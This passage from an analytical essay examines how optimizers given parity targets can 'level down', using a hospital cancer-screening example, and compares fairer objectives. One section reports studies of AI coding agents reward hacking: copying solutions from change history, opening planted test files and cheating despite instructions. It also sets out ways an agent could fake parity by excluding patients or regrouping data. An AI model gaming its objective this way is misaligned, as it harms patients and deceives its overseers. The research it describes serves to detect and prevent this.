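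If some citizens have two votes and others have one, taking away the extra votes gives everyone else more influence. *Political equality, plural voting, and the leveling down objection* (2022) uses such voting systems to challenge the view that equality never justifies leveling down. People who oppose equalizing wages because it would make everyone poorer may still want equal votes, even if unequal votes would produce better government for all. If they do, they can't consistently hold that leveling down is always wrong.

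Other benefits should not be extended because they harm outsiders. US law banned automated calls to cellphones but exempted calls to collect debts owed to or backed by the government. In 2020, the Supreme Court found that the exemption violated free speech. Allowing everyone to make such calls would have treated callers equally but exposed tens of millions of people to many more of them. The Court instead removed the exemption, which spared people the debt collectors' automated calls. Huq finds a similar argument plausible for state laws that favor local businesses over competitors from elsewhere, since extending every such favor could be costly and the favor may have been unjustified.

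Withdrawing a benefit could also create pressure for reform, a tactic Mittelstadt and colleagues suggested for software. A decision in Oregon shows how this might work in government, although officials there gave a different reason for acting.

In March 2004, Benton County was preparing to issue marriage licenses to same-sex couples, as another Oregon county had begun to do. The state's attorney general threatened to sue. The county could go ahead and risk a lawsuit, issue licenses only to opposite-sex couples, or issue none. It chose to issue none until the courts decided whether same-sex marriage was legal, as The Advocate's *Oregon county postpones issuing gay marriage licenses* (2004) reported. A commissioner explained in Democracy Now!'s *Oregon County Temporarily Bans All Marriage* (2004) that the county needed to treat everyone equally.

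Like Jackson, Benton County ended a service for everyone so that it would not have to discriminate in who received it. But Jackson closed its pools to keep Black people out, while the county had been ready to give marriage licenses to same-sex couples. On Brake's test, the county's decision could show concern for those couples. They still didn't get licenses, and advocates of same-sex marriage said they were disappointed that the attorney general had left the county feeling it had no other choice.

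Opposite-sex couples lost little, since they could get a license in a neighboring county, but one couple sued. In August, a judge ordered the county to resume issuing licenses because it had failed to provide a service, according to The Advocate's *Oregon county ordered to resume issuing marriage licenses* (2004). Everyone expected the county to serve only opposite-sex couples. Unlike Jackson, which could close its pools because it had no duty to run them, Benton County could not stop issuing licenses, even temporarily.

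Any pressure the suspension put on the state did not bring quick reform. In November 2004, Oregon voters approved a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage (ACLU). A federal judge ended the ban in May 2014, and Benton County announced right away that it was ready to issue licenses to same-sex couples (Hering 2014, *Oregon 'marriage'*).

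## What a more capable optimizer does with a parity target

Berkeley took down its recordings partly because captioning them would have cost so much. A software optimizer with a parity target makes a similar comparison. It closes the gap in whichever way scores best on its objective, so its choice depends on how raising the worse-off party and lowering the better-off one would each affect its score. Greater capability changes these effects and gives the optimizer new ways to close the gap.

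### The cost of raising and lowering

Suppose an AI agent runs the hospital's screening program, which finds 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in the other. Finding one more cancer in the second group costs $10,000 in new scans and specialists' time. The agent can find one fewer in the first group by slightly changing a threshold, which costs $100. If the managers ask only for equal rates at the lowest cost, the agent spends $2,000 to lower the first group's rate to 70%, rather than $200,000 to raise the second group's to 90%.

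Now suppose the objective also credits the agent with v dollars for each cancer found. Let r be the cost of raising the lower group by one cancer and d the cost of lowering the higher group by one. Closing one point of the gap then has a net cost of

r − v by raising, or d + v by lowering

Raising the lower group is cheaper when v, the value of each cancer found, is greater than (r − d)/2. With these prices, the threshold is $4,950. If a cancer found is worth $4,000, the agent still lowers the higher group, because closing the whole gap by lowering costs $82,000 and closing it by raising costs $120,000. The agent can therefore level down even when its objective includes a substantial value for every cancer found.

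Greater capability mostly reduces r, because changing a threshold is already almost free. If a better system could raise the lower group for $2,000 per cancer, it would do so at any v above $950. If both costs fell to zero, any credit for finding cancers would make raising the lower group the better choice.

But the last few cancers are usually the hardest to find. Suppose the better system can raise the lower group to 80 at $2,000 per cancer, after which each further cancer costs $30,000. Without a parity target, it stops at 80, because the credit for another cancer is only $4,000, and it leaves the higher group at 90 (option B). Adding a parity target makes it also lower the higher group to 80, which adds ten missed cancers and helps nobody.

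The target would help if each further cancer cost $6,000. The agent wouldn't spend that for a $4,000 credit alone, but the net cost of $2,000 is less than the $4,100 it would lose by lowering the higher group, so it would raise the lower group to 90. In this example, a parity target leads the agent to pay for extra help when r is between $4,000 and $8,100, and to level down when r is higher.

Lowering the higher group's rate is also more certain to work. The effect of a threshold change is easy to predict, but new data may not improve the program, and the agent may learn this only after paying for it. Suppose the objective gives one point for equal rates by a deadline and nothing otherwise. If raising the lower group's rate has a 60% chance of success, trying it scores 0.6 on average, while lowering the higher group's rate scores 1. The agent could try raising first and close any remaining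 gap by lowering, but this objective gives it no reason to try.

### What better search changes

A more capable optimizer finds options that score higher on its objective. Whether people benefit depends on what the objective rewards. The table shows what happens as the optimizer finds more of the options on the hospital's menu, when its objective is the total minus six times the gap.

| Options the optimizer finds | Its choice | Score | Cancers found |
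|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B (90, 80) | 110 | 170 |
| A, B and C | C (82, 78) | 136 | 160 |
| All five | D (70, 70) | 140 | 140 |
| All five, and a new program at (90, 90) | (90, 90) | 180 | 180 |

In the first three rows, better search raises the score and lowers the number of cancers found. An optimizer with a monotone objective, such as the total alone, would choose B in all three. Better search also helps under a monotone objective when training has failed. If a network is stuck at 65 and 65, a better training method can find 90 and 80, which is better for both groups and scores higher.

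The last row shows that capability can also remove the harm by making a better equal option available. Suppose the optimizer can set each group's result anywhere up to a ceiling, which is 90 for the higher group and 80 for the lower. At this penalty weight, it chooses 80 for both. If a better system raises the ceilings to 99 and 85, it chooses 85 for both. The lower group gains five, but the higher group is now 14 below its ceiling, up from 10. If the ceilings rise to 99 and 97, it chooses 97 for both, and both groups do better than they do today. In each case the higher group ends up at the lower group's ceiling, so how far it falls short of its own depends on how hard the lower group is to help.

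A better optimizer also levels down more precisely. An engineer who adjusts a threshold by hand might bring the higher group down to 65 when the lower group is at 70. A capable optimizer stops at 70, because going further would reopen the gap and leave more cancers undetected. It also closes small gaps that a less thorough search would miss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues think leveling down is also likely when a data scientist manually tries many changes to a program and keeps the most accurate version that meets a parity threshold.

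### Changing what the target measures

An optimizer can also close a measured gap without changing how well the program works for anyone. The managers see a rate for each group, and that rate depends on which patients are counted, how the hospital groups them and how it records cancers.

A hospital can meet a parity target by changing which patients are counted. The program misses 30 of the lower group's 100 cancers. If the hospital sends 22 of those 30 patients elsewhere before their scans, the program finds 70 of the remaining 78 cancers, or about 90%. The two groups' rates now match, although the program finds no more cancers than before. The hospital would have to predict which cancers the program would miss, and a more capable system could make those predictions more accurately.

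The hospital can close the gap between two groups of districts by redrawing the groups. Suppose the higher group's two districts have rates of 95% and 85%, and the lower group's have rates of 75% and 65%. If the hospital pairs the best district with the worst and the two middle districts with each other, both pairs average 80%. With more districts there are many more possible groupings, and a computer can search them quickly.

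Merging groups can also hide a gap. The merged group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so merging never widens the gap between the best and worst groups and often narrows it. Merging can be justified, because averages for very small groups are unreliable. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that write reports on chest X-rays, keeping the four most common of nine race labels and combining the other five as "Others". Its results can't show whether the systems served patients with those five labels equally well.

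The hospital learns that the program missed a cancer only when someone later finds the cancer. If doctors stop following up patients the program has cleared, the missed cancers never enter the records, and recall appears to be 100% in both groups.

Monotone objectives don't prevent an optimizer from changing who is counted, because monotonicity compares results for a fixed list of parties. If a hospital stops counting patients whose cancers it misses, its average detection rate rises, and so does the rate for the worst-off group.

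The limiting case is an empty population, which has no inequality, so an objective that only minimizes inequality can't rank any outcome above it. Adding the total to the objective usually fixes this, but not always. If the objective is the total minus λ times the gap, an empty hospital scores 0 and option A scores 160 − 20λ, which is negative when λ is above 8. The optimizer would then close the program if that were the only alternative to A. It would not do so if D were also available, because D scores 140 for every λ.

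### Parity measures in language models

Researchers already build parity targets into the training of language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second program that scores answers according to people's preferences. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds constraints such as demographic parity to the reward model, so they shape everything the language model learns from it.

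Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small language models to predict how people would answer survey questions. In one task, the model gave a single set of probabilities for each question, and each country's reward depended on how closely those probabilities matched the answers expected from its people. The researchers compared three ways of combining the rewards: averaging them, using only the lowest (Min), and their own method, APPA, which gives more weight to countries that have been doing badly. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-2-2B. All three measures run from 0 to 1, and the fairness index is 1 when every country gets the same reward.

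| Method | Fairness index | Average reward | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9695 | 0.839 | 0.812 |
| Min | 0.9995 | 0.834 | 0.808 |
| APPA | 0.9994 | 0.861 | 0.843 |

A developer who chose by the fairness index would pick Min, which leaves the worst-served country with a lower score than averaging or APPA does. The gap between Min and APPA is clearer than the gap between Min and averaging, which is small enough to be due to chance. With another model, Qwen3-0.6B, Min did much better than averaging for the worst-served country (0.786 against 0.706).

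Min's training objective doesn't reward leveling down, because lowering a better-off country never raises the lowest reward. Srewa and colleagues suggest that learning can stall when training ignores every country but one. Min also uses the lowest reward on each question, and raising that reward doesn't always help the worst-served country, which is the one with the lowest average over all questions. The harm would come from using the index to choose between the trained models.

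In a harder task, where the model had to rank the possible answers, the index was even less reliable. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on the most common answers raised the index from 0.827 to 0.831, while the average reward fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst-served country's average fell from 0.434 to 0.329. Further training with averaged rewards raised the index to 0.854 and the average reward to 0.469, but the worst-served country's average reached only 0.359, well below its original 0.434. The index compares countries question by question, so it can rise while one country falls further behind overall.

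Bhosale and colleagues warn that a system can have a small gap because it serves everyone badly. On a clinical quality measure that runs from 0 to 100, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 1.9 points between racial groups, while their own system, FairLLaVA, had a gap of 10. But Qwen scored 16.1 overall, against FairLLaVA's 34.3. A model trained with an existing fairness method to hide patients' age, race and sex had smaller gaps on all three than LLaVA-Rad, a specialized medical model, but it scored 9.4 overall, against LLaVA-Rad's 35.8. Bhosale and colleagues think this method made the model lose clinical knowledge.

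To avoid rewarding uniformly poor systems, they used a combined score:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + gap)

This still ranked Qwen above FairLLaVA for race, at 5.6 against 3.1. Bhosale and colleagues attribute such results to poor overall performance combined with small gaps. The hospital's options show a further problem with the formula.

| Option | Score with rates as percentages | Score with rates as fractions |
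|---|---|---|
| A (90, 70) | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| B (90, 80) | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| C (82, 78) | 16 | 0.77 |
| D (70, 70) | 70 | 0.70 |
| E (65, 65) | 65 | 0.65 |

With percentages, D scores highest and even E scores far above B. With fractions, B scores highest, narrowly ahead of C. For two groups of equal size, a gain to the higher group reduces the score whenever the lower group's figure is above 0.5, which is almost always true on a scale of 0 to 100. Training an optimizer on this score would strongly favor leveling down, even though the designers added overall performance to prevent that.

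Some training methods narrow gaps without making any group worse off. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model trained on all their choices served one group much better than the others. The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each. The table shows how often the models picked the answer each group preferred.

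| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| One minority | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Other minority | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Every group gained, but the order reversed, and the majority went from best served to worst served. An optimizer required to close the remaining gap could lower both minorities to 63.5%, which would take away part of their gains.

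The baseline is weak, since the single model agreed with raters 46.9% of the time overall, and guessing between two answers would score about 50%. Gopinadh and colleagues also didn't use the reward models to train a language model. But the result makes sense, because with separate models, groups with conflicting tastes don't have to share one standard.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) compares telling a language model to be fair with using a separate model trained to judge fairness. The instruction narrowed gaps between groups in some cases but substantially reduced accuracy. Using the separate model narrowed them without reducing accuracy, and sometimes improved accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether accuracy fell for one group, but the result is evidence against the idea that language models must perform worse to narrow gaps.

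### Current models and the letter of an objective

An agent that closes the hospital's gap by missing more cancers meets its target but defeats the target's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking and have measured it mostly in coding tasks.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined runs in which AI agents had passed coding tests. On tasks from one benchmark that all the compared models had passed, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% and its later model Fable 5 on 73%. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In many of the violations, agents copied the solution from the project's change history, which the benchmark had left readable.

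Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall to better alignment, because the agents' access to these records and to the internet may have differed between runs. The rate also depends on which tasks are counted, just as the hospital's rate depends on which patients are counted. A model that stops cheating on a task often fails it, and the task is then no longer counted. But Fable 5's rate drops only from 73% to 67% when limited to tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so the change in tasks explains only a small part of the fall.

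Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted the solutions and tests for 89 computer tasks in a folder that the agents could open. Without any warning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general instruction to avoid unintended shortcuts reduced this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests reduced it to zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more with the general warning (59.8%) than without it (47.7%). In another run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents but reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the programs inside.

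Roth and colleagues also found that agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks. This is consistent with agents cheating to save effort, because a shortcut saves more effort on a harder task. It suggests that a parity target would be riskiest where the worse-off group is hardest to help.

More recent models do better on at least one test. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI safety, launched a public tracker on December 1. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, notes that agents have chances to cheat many times a day, so even a low rate can add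 up to frequent dishonesty.

These figures don't support a simple rule that more capable models cheat more, and training may matter more than capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, notes that DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its additional reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The survey does not infer a general effect of model size from comparisons between models.

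### Reasons for doubt

A capable agent may understand that managers who ask for equal detection rates want better care for the lower group, not worse care for the higher one. The falling rates of cheating make this more plausible. Language models also don't seem to favor making some people worse off for the sake of equality unless someone asks for it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people and models divided goods among several recipients. One problem had a single perfectly equal division, which 32.6% of people chose. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 tries and the other models never did, because they favored efficiency. Those models are now old, and the study didn't give them a parity target.

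Knowing what the managers intend can help, but only some optimizers can infer it. A training algorithm that fits a classifier has only the formula to work from, and better search won't give it any information about what the developers meant. Even an agent that understands the managers perfectly may conclude that they mainly want to pass an upcoming audit, in which case making the better-off group worse off could be what they want.

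Real objectives also have many terms, and these often increase the penalty for leveling down. If missed cancers lead to lawsuits and lost revenue, each one could easily cost more than the $4,950 at which the agent in the example switches to raising the lower group. But extra terms discourage only the harms they measure. If the objective counts complaints, missing a cancer adds the least penalty when the patient will never learn of the mistake, and a more capable optimizer would be better at identifying those patients. Extra terms also can't outweigh a strict constraint when leveling down is the only way to meet it in time.

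The main gap in the evidence is that researchers have not yet observed a strong agent making people worse off to meet a parity target. The shortcuts seen in coding tests did not harm patients, and a model that would copy a solution might still refuse to miss a cancer on purpose. Results on one test are also a weak guide to results on another. When Roth and colleagues gave four models two other tests of reward hacking, all four cheated on 78–100% of tasks in one and at most 2% in the other. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also finds that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting doesn't predict its behavior in another.

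The argument is well supported for training algorithms and for developers who choose models by the gaps between groups, because classifiers already level down. Nobody has tested this prediction for agents that read instructions.

### How to test it

Researchers could give agents control of a simulated screening service like the hospital's, with the ability to buy data, retrain the program, change thresholds, transfer patients and edit the group definitions. The researchers would know the best attainable results in advance, so they could tell an unnecessary loss from a real trade-off. They would also measure detection rates on all the original patients, including any the agents had removed, to catch agents that had changed only the measurement. Automatic logs could record each use of a planted shortcut, as they did in Roth and colleagues' tests.

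The researchers should vary the cost of raising the lower group while keeping everything else the same. Suppose finding a cancer is worth $4,000 and lowering the higher group costs $100 per cancer. An agent that minimizes cost will raise the lower group when that costs $2,000 or $6,000 per cancer, and lower the higher group when it costs $10,000. An agent that acts on what the managers meant will raise the lower group at all three prices, or tell the managers that it can't meet the target without harming patients.

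Some runs should replace the patients with something that can't be harmed, such as the flow rates of two pumps. If agents reduce the higher flow rate but don't make the better-served patients worse off, they are probably holding back out of concern about harm. If they do neither, they may have understood the request or missed the shortcut. The researchers could check which by asking them to list every way to meet the target.

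To measure the effect of capability, researchers would need to test successive models with the same tools and access, which Luo and colleagues' comparison did not hold constant. To learn whether rewarding a model for closing gaps teaches it to level down elsewhere, they should also train copies of one model on different objectives, some with a parity penalty and some monotone, and test them all on new tasks.

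If an agent lowered a group's detection rate but openly reported this to the managers, they could reverse the change before patients were harmed. Claude Opus 5 made a similar disclosure in one of Roth and colleagues' runs. It used a planted solution, but said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without it.

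## Objectives that do not reward leveling down, and what each gives up

The hospital's managers don't have to rely on an agent to work out what they meant by a parity target. They can give it another objective. The simplest is the total number of cancers found, which never rewards leveling down but gives no extra weight to the group that the program serves worse. Other objectives favor or protect that group without rewarding a pure loss to the other one. (The mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient does this too.)

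The table shows the choices under seven of these objectives from four sets of options. In the last column, the options are A and a new program that finds 71 cancers in each group, which is one more than A finds in the lower group and 19 fewer in the higher group.

| Objective | All five options | All except B | A or D | A or (71, 71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total, with a floor of 75 | B | C | Neither qualifies | Neither qualifies |
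| Maximin | B | C | Tie | (71, 71) |
| Leximin | B | C | A | (71, 71) |
| Sum of square roots | B | C | A | A |
| Smallest gap, with neither group worse off than under A | B | A | A | A |
| Maximin relative improvement | B | C | A | A |
| Smallest gap among options that are not Pareto-dominated | B | C | A | (71, 71) |

All seven objectives select B when it is available, and none ranks D above A. They give different results when helping the lower group makes the higher group worse off.

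### Minimum rate constraints

A minimum rate constraint sets a floor that every group's rate must reach. The rest of the objective then chooses among the options that meet it. With H and L for the cancers found in the higher and lower groups, a floor of 75 turns the hospital's problem into

maximize H + L subject to H ≥ 75 and L ≥ 75

Option A fails because the program finds only 70 cancers in the lower group, which is below the floor. Option D lowers the higher group to 70 as well, so both groups miss it. Options B and C meet the floor, and the optimizer picks B because its total is larger.

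Mittelstadt and colleagues, who proposed these constraints, demonstrated them on the Adult census data. They gave men and women separate thresholds, tried many combinations, and discarded every classifier that was both less accurate and less fair than another. When they measured fairness by demographic parity, the fairer classifiers gave men fewer positive predictions. When they measured it by the lower of the two groups' rates, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. True negative rates followed a similar pattern.

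The loss in accuracy depends on how high the floor is. More than 75% of the people in the data have a negative label, so a classifier forced to give everyone a positive prediction would be wrong about most of them. Raising women's rate of positive predictions to match men's reduced accuracy more than raising it only to the level women reach under demographic parity. The smaller increase was also more accurate than demographic parity, which was the only one of the three methods that made predictions for men less accurate.

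In the lender example, a floor of 60% would give F as many loans as demographic parity does, take none from M, and lose less accuracy. A floor of 80% would make the two rates equal without taking loans from M, but it would lose five times as much accuracy as parity does. In medical screening, the lost accuracy takes the form of false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that leveling up means deliberately producing more false alarms for disadvantaged groups and paying for the extra follow-up.

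They reported results on the training data because they thought noise in the test data would make the pattern harder to see. The results therefore show how a floor changes the choice of classifier, but not whether the floor would hold for new people. As with parity targets, developers of large networks need to check the floor on held-out data.

Someone also has to choose the floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it makes people discuss how much harm is acceptable in each setting. But a floor of 70 would require no improvement on A, and none of the hospital's five options meets a floor of 85 for every group. The choice among them then depends on how the engineers score failure. If they add up the shortfalls, B is best at 5, followed by C at 10 and A at 15. If they count the groups that reach the floor, A and B tie with one each, and helping a group doesn't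 improve the score unless that group reaches 85.

A floor also doesn't protect anyone above it. Suppose the managers ask for the cheapest program that finds at least 75 cancers in each group. If flagging fewer patients saves money, the agent will let the number found in the higher group fall from 90 to 75. In the first example, the total in the objective, rather than the floor, prevented this drop.

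### Maximin and leximin

Maximin chooses the option whose worst-off group does best. That group's result is 80 under B, 78 under C, 70 under A and D, and 65 under E, so maximin picks B. But it ranks A and D equally, so it would not move an optimizer from D back to A. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the other group's results, which are 90 under A and 70 under D, and chooses A.

Maximin doesn't need the tie-break for some models. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves this for strictly convex losses, where blending the settings of two different models always gives a loss below the average of their two losses. If A and D were models of this kind, a blend would serve the lower group better than either does, so maximin would rank the blend above both.

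Tanji and colleagues state that maximin always gives a Pareto-efficient model, one that no other model dominates, if the losses are merely convex. That condition is too weak because it allows a setting that affects only the better-off group. Once the worst-off group's loss is as low as possible, adjusting such a setting doesn't improve the maximin objective, even if it would help the better-off group and harm nobody. The losses of large neural networks aren't even convex in their settings, so neither guarantee covers them.

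The main drawback of both rules is that they give absolute priority to whoever is worst off. Each would replace A with the program that finds 71 cancers in each group, even though that program misses 18 more cancers overall. They would still switch if the new program found, on average, only a tenth of a cancer more in the lower group.

Tanji and colleagues report a related complaint, that maximin can concentrate too much on one group when there are many. Some researchers have responded by minimizing the worst weighted average over several groups. This spreads priority across more groups, but someone has to decide which weightings to allow.

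### A sum that gives priority to the worse-off

A prioritarian sum applies a strictly increasing, strictly concave function f to each group's result and adds up the values. With the square root as f, B scores 18.43, C 17.89, A 17.85, D 16.73 and E 16.12. C beats A because moving eight detected cancers from the higher group to the lower one raises the sum. D and E score below A because they help neither group, and equality alone adds nothing to the sum.

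Unlike leximin, this objective weighs the size of a loss against the size of a gain, in a way that depends on f. The table shows how much more one extra cancer detection counts in the lower group than in the higher group under option A. It also shows the equal result that would score the same as A, and how many detections in total the optimizer would give up to reach it.

| f(w) | Relative weight of the lower group at A | Equal result that ties with A | Total given up |
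|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 1.13 | 79.7 | 0.6 |
| −1/w | 1.65 | 78.75 | 2.5 |
| −1/w¹⁰ | 15.9 | 74.4 | 11.1 |

Square roots give so little priority here that the optimizer would accept almost no loss in the total to close the gap. The last function comes much closer to leximin, though an optimizer using it would still not choose 71 and 71. All three are prioritarian sums, so the managers need some other reason to prefer one. They could start by asking how many extra missed cancers in the higher group they would accept for one fewer in the lower group.

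The relative weight also depends on the choice of zero point. If the engineers count only the cancers found beyond the 50 in each group that doctors would find without the program, A's results become 40 and 20. The relative weight under square roots then rises from 1.13 to 1.41, although no patient's outcome has changed.

Applying f to detection rates also has the weakness that Thomsen found in parity targets: the group with the lower rate may be better off in other ways.

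### No-harm conditions

A no-harm condition requires that no group do worse than under a stated baseline. Tan and colleagues use an ordinary model, trained without any fairness requirement, as the baseline, and require that the average loss not rise in any group. If the hospital uses A as its baseline, the managers can keep their aim of closing the gap and add the condition:

minimize H − L subject to H ≥ 90 and L ≥ 70

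Only A and B qualify, and B has the smaller gap. The condition blocks D and E, but it also blocks C, even when B isn't available and C is the only way to help the lower group. It would block a program that found 89 cancers in each group, because the higher group would lose one, even though the lower group would gain 19.

The condition therefore protects existing advantages, whether or not the group deserves them. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss American college sports, where prestigious men's programs have historically received much more money than women's. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so narrowing the gap means taking money from some of the men's programs. A no-harm condition with current budgets as its baseline would forbid this.

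Mittelstadt and colleagues think such arguments rarely apply to cancer detection, but screening can also involve scarcity. If a health authority can follow up only a fixed share of the population, flagging more patients in one group may require flagging fewer in the other. The condition would then preserve whatever division of follow-up appointments the baseline produced.

A low baseline removes the protection. If the hospital uses E as its baseline, all five options qualify, and an optimizer that minimizes the gap again ties D and E. This can happen by accident if the engineers train the baseline model poorly. An agent that trains both the baseline and its replacement has a reason to train the baseline badly, so the managers should lock the baseline before the agent starts work.

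The condition is also hard to check when there are many groups. If two programs are equally good, the new one still has a roughly even chance of looking worse for any particular group. With ten groups and independent results, the chance that it looks worse for none of them is about one in a thousand, so a strict test would reject nearly every update. Allowing a small measured loss solves that problem, but if each update becomes the baseline for the next, ten losses of one point could take the higher group from 90 to 80.

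Adding a no-harm condition to a parity objective doesn't make the objective monotone. If the engineers developed a program that found 99 and 81 cancers, the optimizer would still choose B (90 and 80) because its gap is smaller. Nobody would be worse off than under A, but the hospital would miss ten cancers it could have found. Maximizing the total under the same condition avoids this.

### Maximin relative improvement

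Some groups are harder to predict than others, however well developers train a model. Maximin can then concentrate on a group that no model could serve much better. Han and colleagues instead compare how much of its own possible improvement each group gets. A group's relative improvement is

ρ = (R₀ − R) / (R₀ − R*)

where R is the group's average loss under the model, R₀ is its loss under a simple baseline, and R* is the lowest loss that any available model could give that group. A value of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means that the group does as well as it could if developers cared about nobody else. The rule chooses the model with the largest minimum ρ.

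Suppose doctors would find 50 cancers in each group without the program, and the best program for each group alone would find 90 in the higher group and 80 in the lower. Option A gives the higher group 100% of its possible improvement and the lower group 67%. B gives both groups 100%, C gives them 80% and 93% respectively, and D gives them 50% and 67%. The rule ranks B first and A above D. It can still produce ties in other cases, as maximin does, so Han and colleagues recommend leximin when there are more than two groups.

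They prove that no group does worse than under the baseline, provided the baseline is one of the available models. The baseline gives every group a ρ of 0, so the chosen model's lowest ρ can't be below 0.

Minimax regret, an established alternative, lacks this guarantee. It minimizes the largest gap between any group's result and the best result that group could get, measured in units of loss rather than percentages. Han and colleagues compared the two rules on 2018 census data from North Dakota, using age to predict the incomes of full-time workers. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

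| Rule | Relative improvement, white workers | Relative improvement, non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | −74% | 82% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Under minimax regret, the predictions for white workers were worse than if the model had ignored age and predicted the average. On a scale where the possible improvement over predicting the average is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, minimax regret leaves white workers 1.74 units short of their best and non-white workers 1.8 units short. The two shortfalls are almost equal, but the one for white workers is larger than the whole improvement available to them.

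Relative improvement avoids the harm to white workers but reduces the benefit to non-white workers. Non-white workers' improvement falls from 8.2 units to 5.7, while white workers go from being 0.74 units worse off to 0.57 units better off. If each group counts once, the total improvement falls from about 7.5 units to 6.3. Comparing percentages is reasonable if a unit of loss means something different in each group, but less convincing if every unit is the same harm, such as a missed cancer.

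Such differences between groups were common in the census data. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping by race or sex. The possible improvements were close to equal in only 27% of them and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. Each model used a single feature, so the differences might be smaller in models with more features.

The no-harm guarantee is weaker than the condition that Tan and colleagues use, because its baseline is usually a prediction that uses no information about the person. D passes easily, since it finds 20 more cancers in each group than doctors would find without the program. The hospital can't strengthen the guarantee by using A as the baseline, because A already gives the higher group its best possible result, and the formula would divide by zero. Han and colleagues also advise against using a model trained on all the groups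 together, since it is a compromise between them. They acknowledge that changing the baseline generally changes the answer.

For two groups, they show that theirs is the only rule that meets four conditions: it never picks a dominated model, treats the groups alike, doesn't depend on the units of loss, and never makes a group worse off when new options are added, as long as the other group's best possible result stays the same.

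Although this rule is meant to be fair to both groups, it can make the lower group worse off when the higher group's best possible result improves. Suppose a new technique could find 98 cancers in the higher group if engineers designed the program for that group alone, and a compromise version would find 94 in the higher group and 76 in the lower. B now gives the higher group only 83% of its possible improvement, while the compromise gives the higher group 92% and the lower group 87%. The rule therefore selects the compromise, although B is still available. The program then finds four more cancers in the higher group and four fewer in the lower, and the gap grows from 10 to 18.

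### Pareto first, parity second

Developers who want a small gap can first rule out every Pareto-dominated option, then choose the remaining option with the smallest gap. Of the hospital's options, only B remains after the first step. If only A and D are available, A dominates D, so the optimizer rules out D before comparing gaps, despite D's equality.

A trained model has too many possible settings for developers to list them and cross out the dominated ones. Tanji and colleagues solve this with a method called BADR (Bilevel Adaptive Rescalarization), which has two levels. For two groups, it is

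choose q to minimize Fair(w_q), where w_q minimizes q₁F₁(w) + q₂F₂(w)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the groups' average losses, and q₁ and q₂ are weights that add up to 1. The lower level trains the model that minimizes the weighted sum of losses, so no other model can dominate it. The upper level measures how unfair that model is and adjusts the weights to reduce the unfairness. Because the fairness measure affects only the weights, it can shift priority from one group to the other but can't reward raising one group's loss without lowering the other's.

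The tests of BADR used 102 samples of US census records, with logistic regression predicting employment or long commutes, and compared men with women. Unfairness here means treating similar people differently. The table compares BADR with other ways of choosing the weights that also give Pareto-efficient models.

| Method | Accuracy on new data | Unfairness on new data |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 |
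| Equal weights | 76.4% | 0.343 |
| Larger weights for smaller groups | 76.3% | 0.347 |
| Maximin | 76.3% | 0.337 |
| All the weight on one group | 75.9% | 0.318 |

BADR reduced unfairness by 14% compared with equal weights and lost about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. On four datasets where the model predicted a number, such as a student's grade, it reduced a measure of demographic parity violations by about a fifth, and its average error was about 2% larger than with equal weights. These are good results for a method that rules out dominated models, but the comparison doesn't include ordinary fairness penalties, so it doesn't show how much equality developers give up by insisting on efficiency.

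The guarantee covers strongly convex losses, a stricter condition than strict convexity. Logistic regression with a standard adjustment qualifies, but deep networks don't. The guarantee also concerns average losses on the training data, so another model could still have higher recall for both groups on new patients. Tanji and colleagues found that unfairness often has several local minima as the weights change, so the search for weights can stop too early.

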